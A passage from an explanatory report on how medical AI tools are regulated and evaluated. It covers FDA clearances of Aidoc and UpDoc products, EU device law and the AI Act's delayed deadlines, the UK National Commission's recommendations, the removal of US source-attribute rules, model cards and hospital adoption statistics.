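Aidoc claims that its tool produces roughly a tenth as many false alerts as the best tools for single conditions, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Comprehensive Foundation Model AI for Abdomen CT* (2026). The FDA's summary contains no such comparison. In the appendicitis example, a competing tool with ten times as many false alerts would raise 1,980, which means a specificity of only 80%. That would be poor for a leading product, so the company may be counting false alerts differently.

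A tool can still be useful when two-thirds of its alerts are wrong. A false alert makes a radiologist look briefly at a scan that somebody had to read anyway, while a correct one could spare a patient with a dying bowel hours of waiting. However, radiologists may stop responding quickly if they see too many false alerts. The same error rate would be unacceptable in a tool that acted on its own findings, for example by booking surgery.

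### Tools that draft whole reports

Companies have since applied foundation models to more findings. The FDA has cleared another Aidoc triage tool for four problems, including collapsed lung and large aortic aneurysm. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) reports that in September the FDA cleared software that detects and locates abnormalities on chest X-rays. Neither product writes the radiologist's report.

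At least three companies want to take that step, and all of them have breakthrough designation:

- Cognita Chest X-Ray drafts a full report for a radiologist to edit. Its maker's preliminary data showed an 18% gain in reading efficiency, as Hall (2026), in *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA’s Breakthrough Device Designation*, reported in March.
- Aidoc's First Read uses the same underlying architecture as the CT triage tool, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA grants Aidoc Breakthrough Device Designation for chest x-ray AI*. It would draft preliminary reports covering more than 100 findings, writes Reuter (2026), in *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*.
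- Harrison.ai's software also takes in earlier scans and the patient's history. In a pilot study, its drafts cut reporting time by 49%. In a separate internal test, the drafts contained on average 63% of the abnormalities that a radiologist working alone had missed (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*).

These are early figures from the companies themselves, and they do not include how often a radiologist would sign a draft that contains an error. That is the most worrying possibility, because even very experienced radiologists often followed wrong suggestions in the mammogram experiment.

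FDA's Breakthrough designation does not authorise a company to market a device. A company can request the designation at any time before it applies to market the device, and FDA decides within 60 days, according to the agency's *Breakthrough Devices Program* page. Among other criteria, the device must offer more effective treatment or diagnosis of a life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating condition.

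By 30 June 2026, the FDA had granted 1,320 designations and authorised 210 of the devices, or about 16%. Many of the others are still in development, so the remaining 84% is not a failure rate. Aidoc's CT triage tool went from designation to clearance in five months. In late November, Harrison.ai described its drafting software as investigational and not cleared. The FDA does not appear to have authorised either of the other two drafting tools by early December.

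### The cost of a narrow function

Tools that draft reports are much harder to assess than the two cleared products. Aidoc's study needed a yes-or-no judgement on 280 scans for each of 11 findings, or 3,080 judgements in all. The same design would need at least 28,000 judgements for a tool that covers 100 findings. It still would not test whether a report gives the right location and severity, compares the scan correctly with an earlier one, or describes a harmless shadow in a way that leads to a needless biopsy.

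UpDoc and Aidoc avoided most of this difficulty by restricting what their products do. UpDoc won clearance "by keeping the model away from the decisions", as Steptoe puts it. That made the dose easy to check, but it also means the app can't help when a patient reports an unexpected symptom or needs a different drug. Aidoc's tool can flag a blocked bowel but can't rule out other problems on the scan. Much of the appeal of foundation models is that they can handle the unexpected, and these clearances offer little evidence of how well they do it.

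Steptoe expects companies to give the model a little more of the decision with each new product. UpDoc is already working on a far more ambitious project. In September, UpDoc (2026) announced that ARPA-H, the US government's agency for high-risk health research, had chosen it to lead development of an autonomous clinical AI system. The evidence for the diabetes app would be of little use in authorising such a system, because most of it concerns a calculator whose rules a clinician has set.

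## What the European Union and the United Kingdom require

To sell a medical device in the European Union, a company must show that the device meets the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, and then put a CE mark on it. FDA clearance doesn't replace this process. No government agency authorises the device, but for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, a notified body must check it. A notified body is an independent organisation that a national authority designates and the manufacturer pays.

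### From software class to CE mark

The software's class depends on how much harm a wrong decision could do. Under Rule 11 of the EU Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause someone's health to deteriorate seriously or lead to surgery, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Most other medical software is in class I, where the maker can usually declare for itself that the product complies.

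When more than one class fits, the strictest applies, so broadening a product's uses can move it into a stricter class. A company that limits its product to minor rashes could reasonably argue for class IIa. A product that suggests causes for any symptom could end up in class III, because people will ask it about strokes and meningitis.

Every device needs a clinical evaluation, in which the manufacturer gathers and weighs the clinical evidence for the device's stated purpose. EU guidance divides this into three parts for software. For a tool that flags bleeding on head CT scans, the manufacturer would show that the bleeding matters medically, that the software detects it reliably in tests, and that the results are useful for the intended patients in the intended setting. The first part is trivial for bleeding but much harder for a model that writes free text, because the model may connect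 thousands of findings with thousands of conditions and nobody can document every link.

A manufacturer can rely on data from an equivalent device, but it must show close technical and clinical similarity and have sufficient access to the other device's data. Competitors rarely share such data, and two language models may differ in ways that neither maker can describe. The EU therefore has no easy counterpart to 510(k) clearance. For class III devices, the manufacturer normally has to run a clinical investigation (a study in people). For lower classes, it must justify how much evidence is enough, and the notified body must agree.

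The notified body audits the company's quality management system and reviews the technical documentation for its devices. It reviews the documentation for every class III device, but for class IIa and most class IIb devices it needs to review only a sample of the company's devices. Certificates last up to five years, and the notified body audits the company again at least once a year.

After a device goes on sale, its manufacturer must follow a plan for collecting data on its use. It must update a safety report at least every two years for class IIa devices and every year for classes IIb and III. It must also report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 10 days if someone has died or their health has unexpectedly and seriously worsened. These periods start only when the manufacturer learns of the incident, and it may take months for anyone to connect a patient's decline with a plausible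 but wrong answer from the device that a doctor followed.

### A language model with a CE mark

Language models have reached the European market under these rules. Prof. Valmed, from the German company Validated Medical Information, received a CE mark as a class IIb device in 2025. A doctor types a clinical question, and its language model answers from a curated collection of medical sources.

The CE mark means that the product has passed the European check for its stated purpose, but a hospital can't learn from it what the evidence was. Under the regulation, manufacturers must publish a summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and class III devices, so the clinical evaluation of a class IIb tool can stay private. The FDA's public summary for UpDoc at least recorded that the company had done no clinical study. A hospital considering a CE-marked language model should ask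 to see the clinical evaluation report. The manufacturer may refuse, and the hospital can take that into account in its decision.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets extra requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Medical software falls into this group if device law requires a notified body to check it. The law firm Taylor Wessing says this covers the vast majority of AI medical devices, with few exceptions, such as certain class I products.

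Much of what the AI Act requires resembles what device manufacturers already do.

| Subject | Medical Device Regulation | AI Act |
|--|--|--|
| Risk management | Risks to patients and users | The same, plus risks to fundamental rights such as equal treatment |
| Data | Enough clinical data to support the stated purpose | Relevant, representative training and test data, with checks for bias |
| Records | Technical documentation | The same, plus automatic logs while the system runs |
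| Information for users | Instructions for use | Accuracy, known limits and how to interpret the output |
| Human oversight | Safe, usable design | A design that lets people understand, override and stop the system |
| Accuracy | Reliable performance for the stated purpose | Declared accuracy measures, plus resistance to errors and attacks |
| After sale | Surveillance plan and incident reports | Monitoring plan and, for devices, reports of breaches of fundamental rights |

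The data requirements are the hardest to meet for a product built on someone else's foundation model, because the manufacturer usually can't show that the original training data were representative of European patients. The AI Act partly addresses this by requiring the manufacturer and the model's supplier to agree in writing what information and technical access the supplier will provide. Free and open-source tools are exempt unless they are general-purpose models. A small device company may still struggle to get useful terms from a very large supplier.

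The Act also requires manufacturers to help the people overseeing a tool stay aware of automation bias. This is worthwhile but undemanding, and manufacturers do not have to measure how often doctors catch the tool's errors. The Act sets no minimum accuracy. It also does not require evidence that patients benefit, so it cannot replace the clinical evaluation.

### The Digital Omnibus and the 2028 date

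Manufacturers of medical devices have until 2 August 2028 to meet these high-risk requirements. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act to postpone the deadline to that date. Parliament approved the regulation on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. The Official Journal published it on 24 July, and it entered into force three days later.

The Omnibus delays the high-risk rules for medical devices by one year from their original start date of 2 August 2027. The original AI Act set that date for AI in regulated products, as an exception to the general start date of 2 August 2026 for high-risk AI. The two dates are easy to confuse. Taylor Wessing describes a one-year postponement from 2 August 2027, but later in the same article gives 2 August 2026 as the original date. One recital of the Omnibus (an introductory paragraph that gives reasons for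 the law) also gives 2 August 2026 as the initial date for high-risk obligations in general, though it mentions that the initial dates for the two groups differ. Another recital has all the Act's rules applying by August 2027.

The reason for the delay was that the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. Several of the missing pieces will arrive late even under the new timetable:

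- The European Commission has until 1 August 2027 to publish guidelines on combining the AI Act with product laws.
- By 2 August 2027 it must specify which AI Act requirements can be relaxed because device law already gives equal protection.
- Notified bodies for devices must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Until then, they can check AI Act requirements if the authorities have already assessed their competence.

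A manufacturer will thus have only a year between learning which duties it can drop and having to meet the rest. It may have to prepare documents that turn out to be unnecessary.

A manufacturer that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before the August 2028 deadline can keep selling that type without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline in 2030, which could affect some tools for public hospitals. The exemption gives companies a reason to launch early and then leave the product unchanged. Replacing the underlying language model would probably count as a significant change, so a company might keep an outdated model in use to avoid the extra work. That would be bad for patients, because the models are improving quickly.

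The Omnibus also narrows the definition of a safety component. AI built into a device only for convenience or user assistance no longer makes the device high-risk, unless a failure would endanger someone's health. For example, an assistant that helps a technician find a scanner menu would not make the scanner high-risk. UpDoc's conversational software probably wouldn't be exempt, because a wrongly recorded blood sugar reading could lead to a dangerous dose.

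### One law or two

Taylor Wessing reports that MedTech Europe, BVMed in Germany and other trade associations wanted more than a delay. They asked for the AI requirements to be applied through device law alone. The European Parliament proposed much the same thing, but this was rejected in the final compromise.

The main argument for a single route is that it avoids duplication. A manufacturer that already has a risk file, a quality system and a surveillance plan gains little from describing them again in another law's terms. Extra checks also take up notified bodies' time, and the expense is hardest on small companies. Makers of industrial machinery successfully made a similar argument. Under the Omnibus, AI in machinery will follow machinery law, and the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to that law by August 2028.

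The European Union argues that devices should stay under both laws because the AI Act covers risks specific to AI, including bias, unpredictable behaviour and lack of transparency. It says that the Act complements product laws without duplicating them, and that companies can include the AI checks in their existing systems. Smaller companies can provide the technical documentation on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept.

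The claim that there is no duplication is hard to accept, since the same Omnibus sets up a procedure for removing it. But device law also has real gaps, for example on automatic logs, which would let an investigator see what output a doctor received from a model on the day a patient was harmed. Whether manufacturers have to keep these logs matters much more than which law requires them. Moving devices out of the high-risk rules at once would have left such requirements without direct force until device law was rewritten. The machinery solution avoids that gap by requiring the new text by a fixed date, and it would suit medical devices too.

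In December 2025 the Commission proposed a wider revision of device law, COM(2025) 1023, which would make the device rules the main framework and apply the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent. Notified bodies would check AI-specific requirements during the ordinary conformity assessment. Taylor Wessing expects the argument about double regulation to continue over this proposal. It does not appear to have become law by early December 2026, so manufacturers have to plan for both the device rules and the AI Act.

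### What the United Kingdom requires now

Great Britain still regulates medical devices under 2002 regulations that implemented older EU directives, while Northern Ireland follows the EU's Medical Device Regulation. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) is the regulator for the whole UK. Great Britain requires devices in class IIa and above to have a certificate from an approved body, the British counterpart of a notified body, but it also accepts many devices with a CE mark. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had stronger duties to monitor their devices after sale and report serious incidents.

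Great Britain's older rules have no equivalent of the EU's Rule 11, so much software that would need outside review in the EU can be sold in Great Britain as class I. The manufacturer declares that the product complies and registers it with the MHRA. HTN, a health technology news site, reports in *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* that many AI devices reach the market this way, leaving authorities with a limited understanding of their risks and benefits.

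The MHRA recently issued guidance on ambient voice technology, software that listens to a consultation and writes it up. The agency confirms that these products are not regulated as devices if they are intended only to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. It tells users to think carefully about how to deploy them safely, which leaves hospitals and surgeries to catch errors such as an invented diagnosis.

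### The National Commission's recommendations

In September 2025 the MHRA set up the independent National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to advise on new rules. Its call for evidence drew 761 responses, according to *AI in healthcare*, a summary by the law firm Browne Jacobson. HTN reports that 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework is sufficient to ensure safety and performance, 61% thought the requirements for clinical evidence were too weak, and 65% wanted more done about surveillance after sale.

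The 73% can't be taken as the opinion of doctors or the public, because respondents chose to answer the call for evidence, and people with complaints were probably more likely to do so. The Commission also drew on national polling and on workshops with 78 members of the public in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York, who put accuracy first and regarded human oversight as a critical condition for using AI.

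The Commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) describes four main ones:

- The MHRA should introduce staged authorisation, in which a new model starts under close supervision and earns fuller authorisation by performing well.
- Manufacturers' devices should undergo continuous monitoring for as long as they remain in use.
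- Anyone should be able to look up safety information about a particular AI device, including adverse incidents.
- The MHRA should have stronger enforcement powers. HTN adds that these include fines for manufacturers that break the law.

The Commission also wants to revise the classification system so that some software now in class I gets more scrutiny before use. It recommends contracts that state which risks the manufacturer controls and which the healthcare provider controls, so that frontline staff don't carry all the responsibility after a purchase. Patients should have access to redress if their care falls below a reasonable standard.

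### How learner plates might work for a model

The MHRA compares staged authorisation to the L-plates on learner drivers' cars in Britain. A manufacturer might begin with a few hospitals that have shown they can manage AI safely, collect evidence there under extra controls, and then apply for full authorisation. This approach would be useful for language models because supervised use would show how clinicians respond to the advice before the tool is used nationwide.

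Unlike a driving instructor, who can see the road and reach the brake, a doctor who supervises a model may be unable to spot an error or step in. The fact the model missed could be deep in the record, or the doctor could be too busy to look. The first stage would protect patients only if hospitals measured how often supervisors caught errors.

Small pilots are also weak evidence about rare harm. If a model advises on 3,000 patients in the first stage without a severe error, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, by the rule of three. At that rate, a million uses a year in the National Health Service (NHS) could lead to 1,000 severe errors. The MHRA would do better to widen access in steps, requiring more cases at each, than to move straight from a pilot to full authorisation.

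The scheme also needs rules for leaving the first stage. Hospitals will have trained staff and changed their routines around the tool, and the manufacturer will have invested in the launch, so the MHRA will face pressure to let it continue even if the results are mediocre. The MHRA could resist this more easily if it set the required results beforehand. It would also have to decide whether a major update sends a product back to the first stage. Manufacturers would put off improvements if every update did so, but without any reassessment the evidence would soon describe a version no longer in use.

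Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, the charity that supported the Commission's research, said "the real test" would be whether the NHS has the capacity and skills to introduce and monitor AI safely. Hospitals with spare staff and good data systems are the most likely to host the first stage, so a model could pass there and then fail in hospitals with fewer staff to monitor it.

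### From recommendation to law

The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, less than four weeks after the Commission published them. The MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026) sets out delivery priorities and first steps for each recommendation. On the same day, the agency opened applications for the third phase of AI Airlock, its programme for testing regulatory approaches with real products, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). This phase focuses on monitoring products after sale.

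Acceptance doesn't change what manufacturers must do today. Companies can't yet apply for staged authorisation, and the public can't yet search for a device's safety record in the way the Commission described. Some of the stronger powers will probably need legislation.

The table separates requirements that manufacturers must meet now from those that apply later or are only proposed. The American column leaves out decision support software that Congress has excluded from device law.

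| | European Union | United Kingdom (Great Britain) | United States |
|--|--|--|--|
| Check before sale | Notified body for class IIa and above | Approved body for class IIa and above, or a CE mark; self-declaration for most class I software | FDA authorisation for most diagnostic and treatment software |
| Evidence before sale | Clinical evaluation | Clinical evaluation under older rules | Usually equivalence to an older device |
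| After sale | Surveillance plan, safety reports, serious incident reports | Much the same since June 2025 | Reports of deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions |
| Adopted but not yet applicable | AI Act's high-risk rules, from 2 August 2028 | None | None specific to generative AI |
| Only proposed | Device law as the main framework for medical AI | Staged authorisation, lifelong monitoring, public safety search, fines; accepted by the government | Risk grid, competency tests and closer monitoring for generative devices |

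The differences are largest for a tool that lists possible diagnoses for a doctor and shows its sources. A company can sell such a tool without outside review in the United States but not in the EU. From August 2028, new products of this kind in the EU must also meet the AI Act. In Great Britain, the company may be able to register the tool as class I on its own declaration. A company that wants early sales will probably start in the United States, so the first patients whose doctors use the tool will have the least outside protection.

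## What has to be disclosed about the model

When no outside body checks a tool before sale, buyers and users depend on what its maker tells them. Even when a regulator has reviewed the tool, most of the evidence stays confidential. The people who have to trust the model make different decisions about it, so they need different information.

| Who | What they have to decide | What they can use |
|--|--|--|
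| Regulator | Whether the product may go on sale | Full test results, sources of training data, known failures, planned changes |
| Device maker building on another company's model | Whether the model suits the product, and when to retest it | Exact version, known weaknesses, topics the model refuses, notice of updates |
| Hospital | Whether to buy the tool, and for which patients | Results by patient group and test site, known failures, version history |
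| Clinician | Whether to rely on the tool for the patient in the room | Which patients it is not for, and its commonest serious errors |
| Patient | Whether to accept the tool's part in their care | What the software does, who checks it, and where to complain |

Disclosing more detail doesn't always help. A hospital can act on a test result showing that the tool misses a third of strokes in people under 50, but it can do little with a list of the websites and journals in the model's training data. A clinician needs perhaps two lines of this information before the tool gives an answer. Explanations of single answers are a separate matter, because they concern one patient and not how the model performs overall.

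### What public FDA summaries leave out

For most authorised devices, the main public record is a summary on the FDA's website, which the maker usually writes. Eric Wu, James Zou and colleagues (2021) read the summaries of 130 AI devices for *How Medical AI Devices Are Evaluated*. They found only retrospective tests for 126 devices and no sample size for 59. Only 17 summaries mentioned performance in different demographic groups.

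Lin and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, covering 691 devices cleared up to 2023.

| Missing from the summary | Share of 691 devices |
|--|--|
| Study design | 46.7% |
| Size of the training sample | 53.3% |
| Patients' demographics | 95.5% |
| Patient outcomes | More than 99% |

Only three summaries reported patient outcomes, and six reported data from randomised trials.

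The demographic figure depends on how strictly the auditors counted. *A Scoping Review of Reporting Gaps in FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) covered almost the same devices and found patients' ages in about 18% of summaries, but race or ethnicity in only 3.6%. On either count, most summaries don't say whom the maker tested the device on.

The FDA may have seen the missing figures, but a hospital whose patients are mostly over 75 can't tell whether the maker found good results in that age group, found bad ones or never looked.

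The audits cover older devices. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA suggested that makers include a model card, a structured summary of a model's purpose, data, test results and limits. Recent summaries still vary widely. Aidoc's gives the number of scans and sites and the accuracy for each finding, while UpDoc's contains no performance figures.

Published studies can fill some of the gaps if researchers report them properly, and several checklists now set out what to report. TRIPOD-LLM (2025) is for studies that develop or test language models, and its items include the model's version and the prompts. DECIDE-AI (2022) covers small, early studies in live care, which focus on how people use the tool and what goes wrong. CONSORT-AI (2020) adds 14 items to the usual standard for randomised trials, including how the researchers handled poor-quality inputs and whether they analysed the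 tool's errors. Plana and colleagues (2022) checked 41 randomised trials of machine learning tools and found that none met every CONSORT-AI item. Thirty-eight had no error analysis, which is probably the part a hospital most wants to read. Some of these trials began before the checklist existed, so later ones may do better.

### The health records rule and its removal

American hospitals also had a source of information in their record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a certification programme for this software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software for some Medicare programmes, and 96% had it in 2021. ONC (2024) added requirements for predictive tools to the certification programme in its HTI-1 rule.

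From January 2025, certified software that came with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to make 31 "source attributes" available to users. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists many of them, including who developed and funded the tool, what it is for, which uses are out of scope, what data the developer used for training and testing, and whether the tool takes demographic data as an input. The software had to show users a plain-language description or link to one. Developers also had to manage the tools' risks.

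These requirements end on 28 December 2026. ONC proposed removing them in December 2025 and finalised the removal on 26 October 2026 in a rule called HTI-5. ONC had proposed eliminating 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria (Covington, *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program*, 2026). The final rule eliminated only 14 and revised seven (Vaidya, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, 2026), but it still removed both the source attributes and the risk management duties (Pennic, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, 2026).

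When ONC proposed the change, its main argument was that nobody used the information. Developers had told the office that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background for it. ONC had no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened a source attribute. In 2024 it had predicted that better sepsis tools alone would save up to $3 billion over ten years, but it saw no sign of those savings.

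Record vendors also complained that it was unfair that they had to disclose this information when other companies selling similar AI to hospitals did not. ONC had no power to make those companies disclose it. The vendors' trade group, the EHR Association (2026), said it was pleased that the final rule adopted a number of its recommendations, but its statement didn't mention source attributes. The government's expected savings of $1.55 billion are for the whole rule, so they give little indication of what the attributes cost.

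Most public comments on this part of the proposal opposed it, according to Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). The California Attorney General (2026) compared the attributes to a nutrition label. Some commenters accepted that clinicians rarely read the attributes during care but said the main readers were the hospital staff who buy AI tools and oversee their safety. These staff could ask for the attributes before a tool went live and later compare the vendor's promises with the results.

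The opponents of removal have the better case, although neither side has much data. ONC proposed removing the attributes less than a year after they became compulsory, which left little time for hospitals to use them in a purchase or for researchers to publish a study of their effects. Hospital committees don't usually publish their deliberations, so the lack of public evidence is unsurprising. The vendors could have settled part of the question by counting how often anyone opened the pages. Their complaint about unequal treatment is fair, but it is a better argument for extending the requirement to their competitors than for removing it.

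ONC considers the safety of algorithms a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare. But Nonalgorithmic points out that many decision support tools in record software fall outside FDA review. The discrimination rule requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their tools use factors such as race, sex or age. Hospitals will now have to ask vendors for this information, which vendors used to have to provide.

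A hospital can write the 31 attributes into its purchase contract and require new ones with each model update, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. A large hospital group will probably get them, but a rural hospital with only one possible supplier has much less bargaining power.

### A model card, filled in

Hospitals that want to ask for this information can use an existing model card instead of designing a form. The Coalition for Health AI, an American group of health systems, technology companies and others, publishes the card, and developers fill it in voluntarily. It includes much the same information as the source attributes. The shortened example below is for an imaginary tool that suggests possible diagnoses to primary care doctors, and all the figures are invented.

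| Part of the card | What the developer might write |
|--|--|
| Version and regulatory status | Version 2.3, September 2026; not reviewed by the FDA |
| Intended use and users | Lists up to five possible diagnoses for adults with new symptoms, for doctors to consider |
| Out-of-scope use | Children, pregnancy, emergencies |
| Known risks | Often misses drug side effects if the medication list is out of date |
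| Foundation model | A licensed general-purpose language model |
| Development data | Fine-tuned on 40,000 visits at three hospital groups; original training data not known |
| Maintenance | Retested every three months |
| Usefulness | Correct diagnosis on the list in 88% of 1,200 past visits |
| Fairness | 89% for 1,100 English speakers, 81% for 100 other patients |
| Safety | No dangerous omissions in 300 cases that doctors reviewed |
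| Funding | The developer |

This is a good card by current standards. A hospital can see at once that it shouldn't put the tool in its children's clinic, and that it should check whether its medication lists are up to date. The results need more careful reading. With only 100 patients who don't speak English, the 81% has a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.81 × 0.19 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.08

The true figure could be between about 73% and 89%, so the tool may work equally well for both groups or much worse for one. The safety test found no dangerous omissions, but by the rule of three, they could still occur in one case out of 100.

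Even a complete card like this would leave out most of what mattered in the earlier trials. It doesn't show whether doctors make better diagnoses with the tool, or how often they follow it when it is wrong. The 88% comes from patients at other hospitals, and the buyer can't tell how well its own doctors would have done on the same visits. The developer wrote the entire card. A tool that performs poorly can still have an excellent card, because the card doesn't set a minimum level of performance.

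The hospital needs a dated list of changes to the tool, including changes to the underlying language model, because a single version number doesn't show what changed or when. If doctors notice that the tool has become worse at spotting thyroid disease since the spring, they can then check what changed in the spring.

### The supplier behind the device

The developer in the example doesn't know what data its supplier used for the original training, as is common for companies that build on another company's model. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that the supplier can also influence which questions the model refuses, how it formats its answers and which version is running. The device maker may have little access to information about any of this.

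Suppose a hospital uses a poisons tool built on a general language model, and the model's supplier tightens its policy on overdoses to protect people at risk of suicide. The policy may be sensible for a public chatbot, but it could make the tool refuse to give doctors the dose of an antidote. Formatting changes can also do harm. If the device maker's software looks for allergies under a particular heading and the updated model words that heading differently, the software may not display the allergy warning.

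Suppliers often let customers stay on a fixed version of a model for a while, so that it doesn't change unexpectedly. When the supplier withdraws that version, the device maker has to retest its product on the supplier's timetable. A maker that runs its own downloaded copy of a model such as MedGemma avoids this problem, since nobody else can change the copy, but it still may not know everything that went into the training. European law will require many suppliers and makers to have a written agreement about sharing information. In the United States, the FDA has only asked for comments on how makers should detect and evaluate changes to a supplier's model, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

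The FDA's August discussion paper raises another possibility, a "Foundation Model Device Master File". The agency already accepts master files for other components. A company that makes a special plastic, for example, can send the recipe straight to the FDA and let its customers refer to the file in their applications without seeing it. A model developer could do the same. HLTH (2026) lists what the file might contain: training methods, known limitations, safety measures and evaluations specific to healthcare. Filing would be voluntary and the contents confidential.

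If 20 companies build devices on one model, FDA reviewers could study the model's file once and refer back to it, instead of reading 20 incomplete descriptions by companies that don't know all the details. But Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that the file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective.

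Model developers may have little reason to file, especially if healthcare is a small part of their sales. They would have to update the file with every new version, and the large developers release several a year. Their lawyers may also dislike having a written list of known weaknesses that somebody could demand in a lawsuit, and their researchers may not want to describe training methods to outsiders. The main incentive to file is commercial, because a device maker choosing between two similar models would probably prefer the one that gets its device through review faster. The FDA could strengthen this incentive by asking for more testing of devices whose supplier hasn't filed.

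Even if every developer filed confidentially with the FDA, device makers and hospitals still wouldn't know what the filings contained. Each filing therefore needs a companion document for customers. This document could leave out the training methods, but it should list the model's known weaknesses and commit the developer to giving notice of changes. Device makers need that notice more than they need the training methods, because they use it to decide when to retest.

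### Whether anyone reads the documents

Disclosure is useful only if somebody reads the documents and acts on them. There is some evidence that hospitals collect them. *ONC HTI-1*, part of a guide to governing clinical AI, requires the source attributes on its checklist for new tools, and reports that several major academic medical centres adopted the model card format for their governance programmes. This suggests that the rule influenced hospitals with specialist staff, but it doesn't show that any of them rejected a bad tool because of its model card.

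The evidence is even weaker for clinicians. ONC found no published research showing that the attributes had improved how healthcare organisations evaluate or use AI, and even opponents of removing them accepted that few clinicians read them at the bedside. A warning shown when a doctor opens the tool for a child patient would probably help more than a description of the same limit two clicks away.

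Records of a tool's use can show what a model card can't, such as how often human reviewers disagree with it. Medicare is running a pilot called WISeR in six states, in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained records of the pilot through a lawsuit and released a second set in October 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic, the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas, but 84% had approval after clinician review, so the reviewers approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. Part of that gap may be intentional, if the software passes doubtful requests to people. But the gap matters to patients because the vendors earn part of their pay from savings on denials, which a model card could have disclosed.

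In the United Kingdom, the planned public search for safety information would give patients some access to such records. Elsewhere, patients would usually have to get them through a hospital, a regulator or a court.

Researchers could test whether disclosure changes decisions by giving purchasing committees a set of tools to assess, some with a serious hidden fault. Some committees, chosen at random, would also receive a model card that mentions the fault. If they rejected the faulty tools no more often than the other committees, ONC would have been right about the cards, at least in their present form. The experiment would cost far less than a clinical trial, but nobody appears to have run it.

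## How hospitals and clinicians decide whether to use a tool

A hospital may not know whether a tool will work on its own wards even after reading everything the vendor discloses. American hospitals often have to decide whether to use a tool, because those that use AI apply it to about nine different tasks on average. This figure comes from a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals, reported in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026). The survey found that 81% of hospitals used some form of AI. More used generative AI (77%) than predictive AI (69%), which estimates things like a patient's risk of falling.

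| Use of AI | Share of US hospitals, 2025 |
|--|--|
| Writing notes from recorded consultations | 73% |
| Predicting risks for inpatients | 70% |
| Helping to interpret medical images | 55% |
| Clinical decision support | 54% |
| Recommending treatments | 41% |
| Chatbot for patients | 32% |

Hospital use of generative AI has grown fast, but the growth is easy to overstate. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) reported in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* that 31.5% of hospitals used generative AI built into their record software in 2024. The comparable figure for 2025 is 61%, not 77%, because the 77% also includes tools outside the record. A hospital also counts as a user even if only one department has switched a tool on. In a Deloitte survey reported by HIT Consultant (2026), about 30% of health systems ran generative AI at scale in selected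 areas, but only 2% had it across the whole organisation.

The latest national figures on local testing are from 2024 and cover only predictive AI. ONC's *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* gives the share of hospitals that tested their models on their own data. Its breakdown by hospital type appears to count only hospitals that tested all or most of their models.

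| Tested for | At least a few models | All or most models | Hospitals in a group | Independent hospitals |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 76% | 41% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 62% | 31% |

Independent hospitals were also much less likely to use predictive AI (37%, against 86% of hospitals in a group). Combined with the figures on testing, this means roughly 65% of hospitals in a group both used predictive AI and tested most of it for accuracy, compared with 15% of independent hospitals. Hospitals reported all this themselves, and the figures don't account for how many records each test used.

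Hospitals' size and money matter less for their use of generative AI than for their use of predictive AI. Richwine and colleagues found that critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly remote, were 8 percentage points less likely than others to use predictive AI but not clearly less likely to use generative AI. In *AI use is growing in healthcare*, Taylor (2026) interviews an Oklahoma researcher who wants more investment in hospitals that can't afford to evaluate AI and introduce it safely. Slow adoption may be sensible for such hospitals.

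### From a problem to a signature

A hospital considering a language model that reads nurses' notes and test results and warns of possible sepsis should start by stating the problem. The *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026), from the Health Sector Coordinating Council, an American industry group that works on cybersecurity, has a template for justifying a use before any vendor review begins. "Patients with sepsis on our medical wards wait three hours for antibiotics" is a usable statement because the hospital can measure the wait again later. If most of the delay is in the pharmacy, an earlier warning won't help and the hospital should refuse the tool.

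Many projects seem to skip this step. In *Health systems invest billions in AI but clinical leaders aren't sold* (Dyrda, 2026), chief medical and nursing officers say that investment in AI is outpacing strategic discipline.

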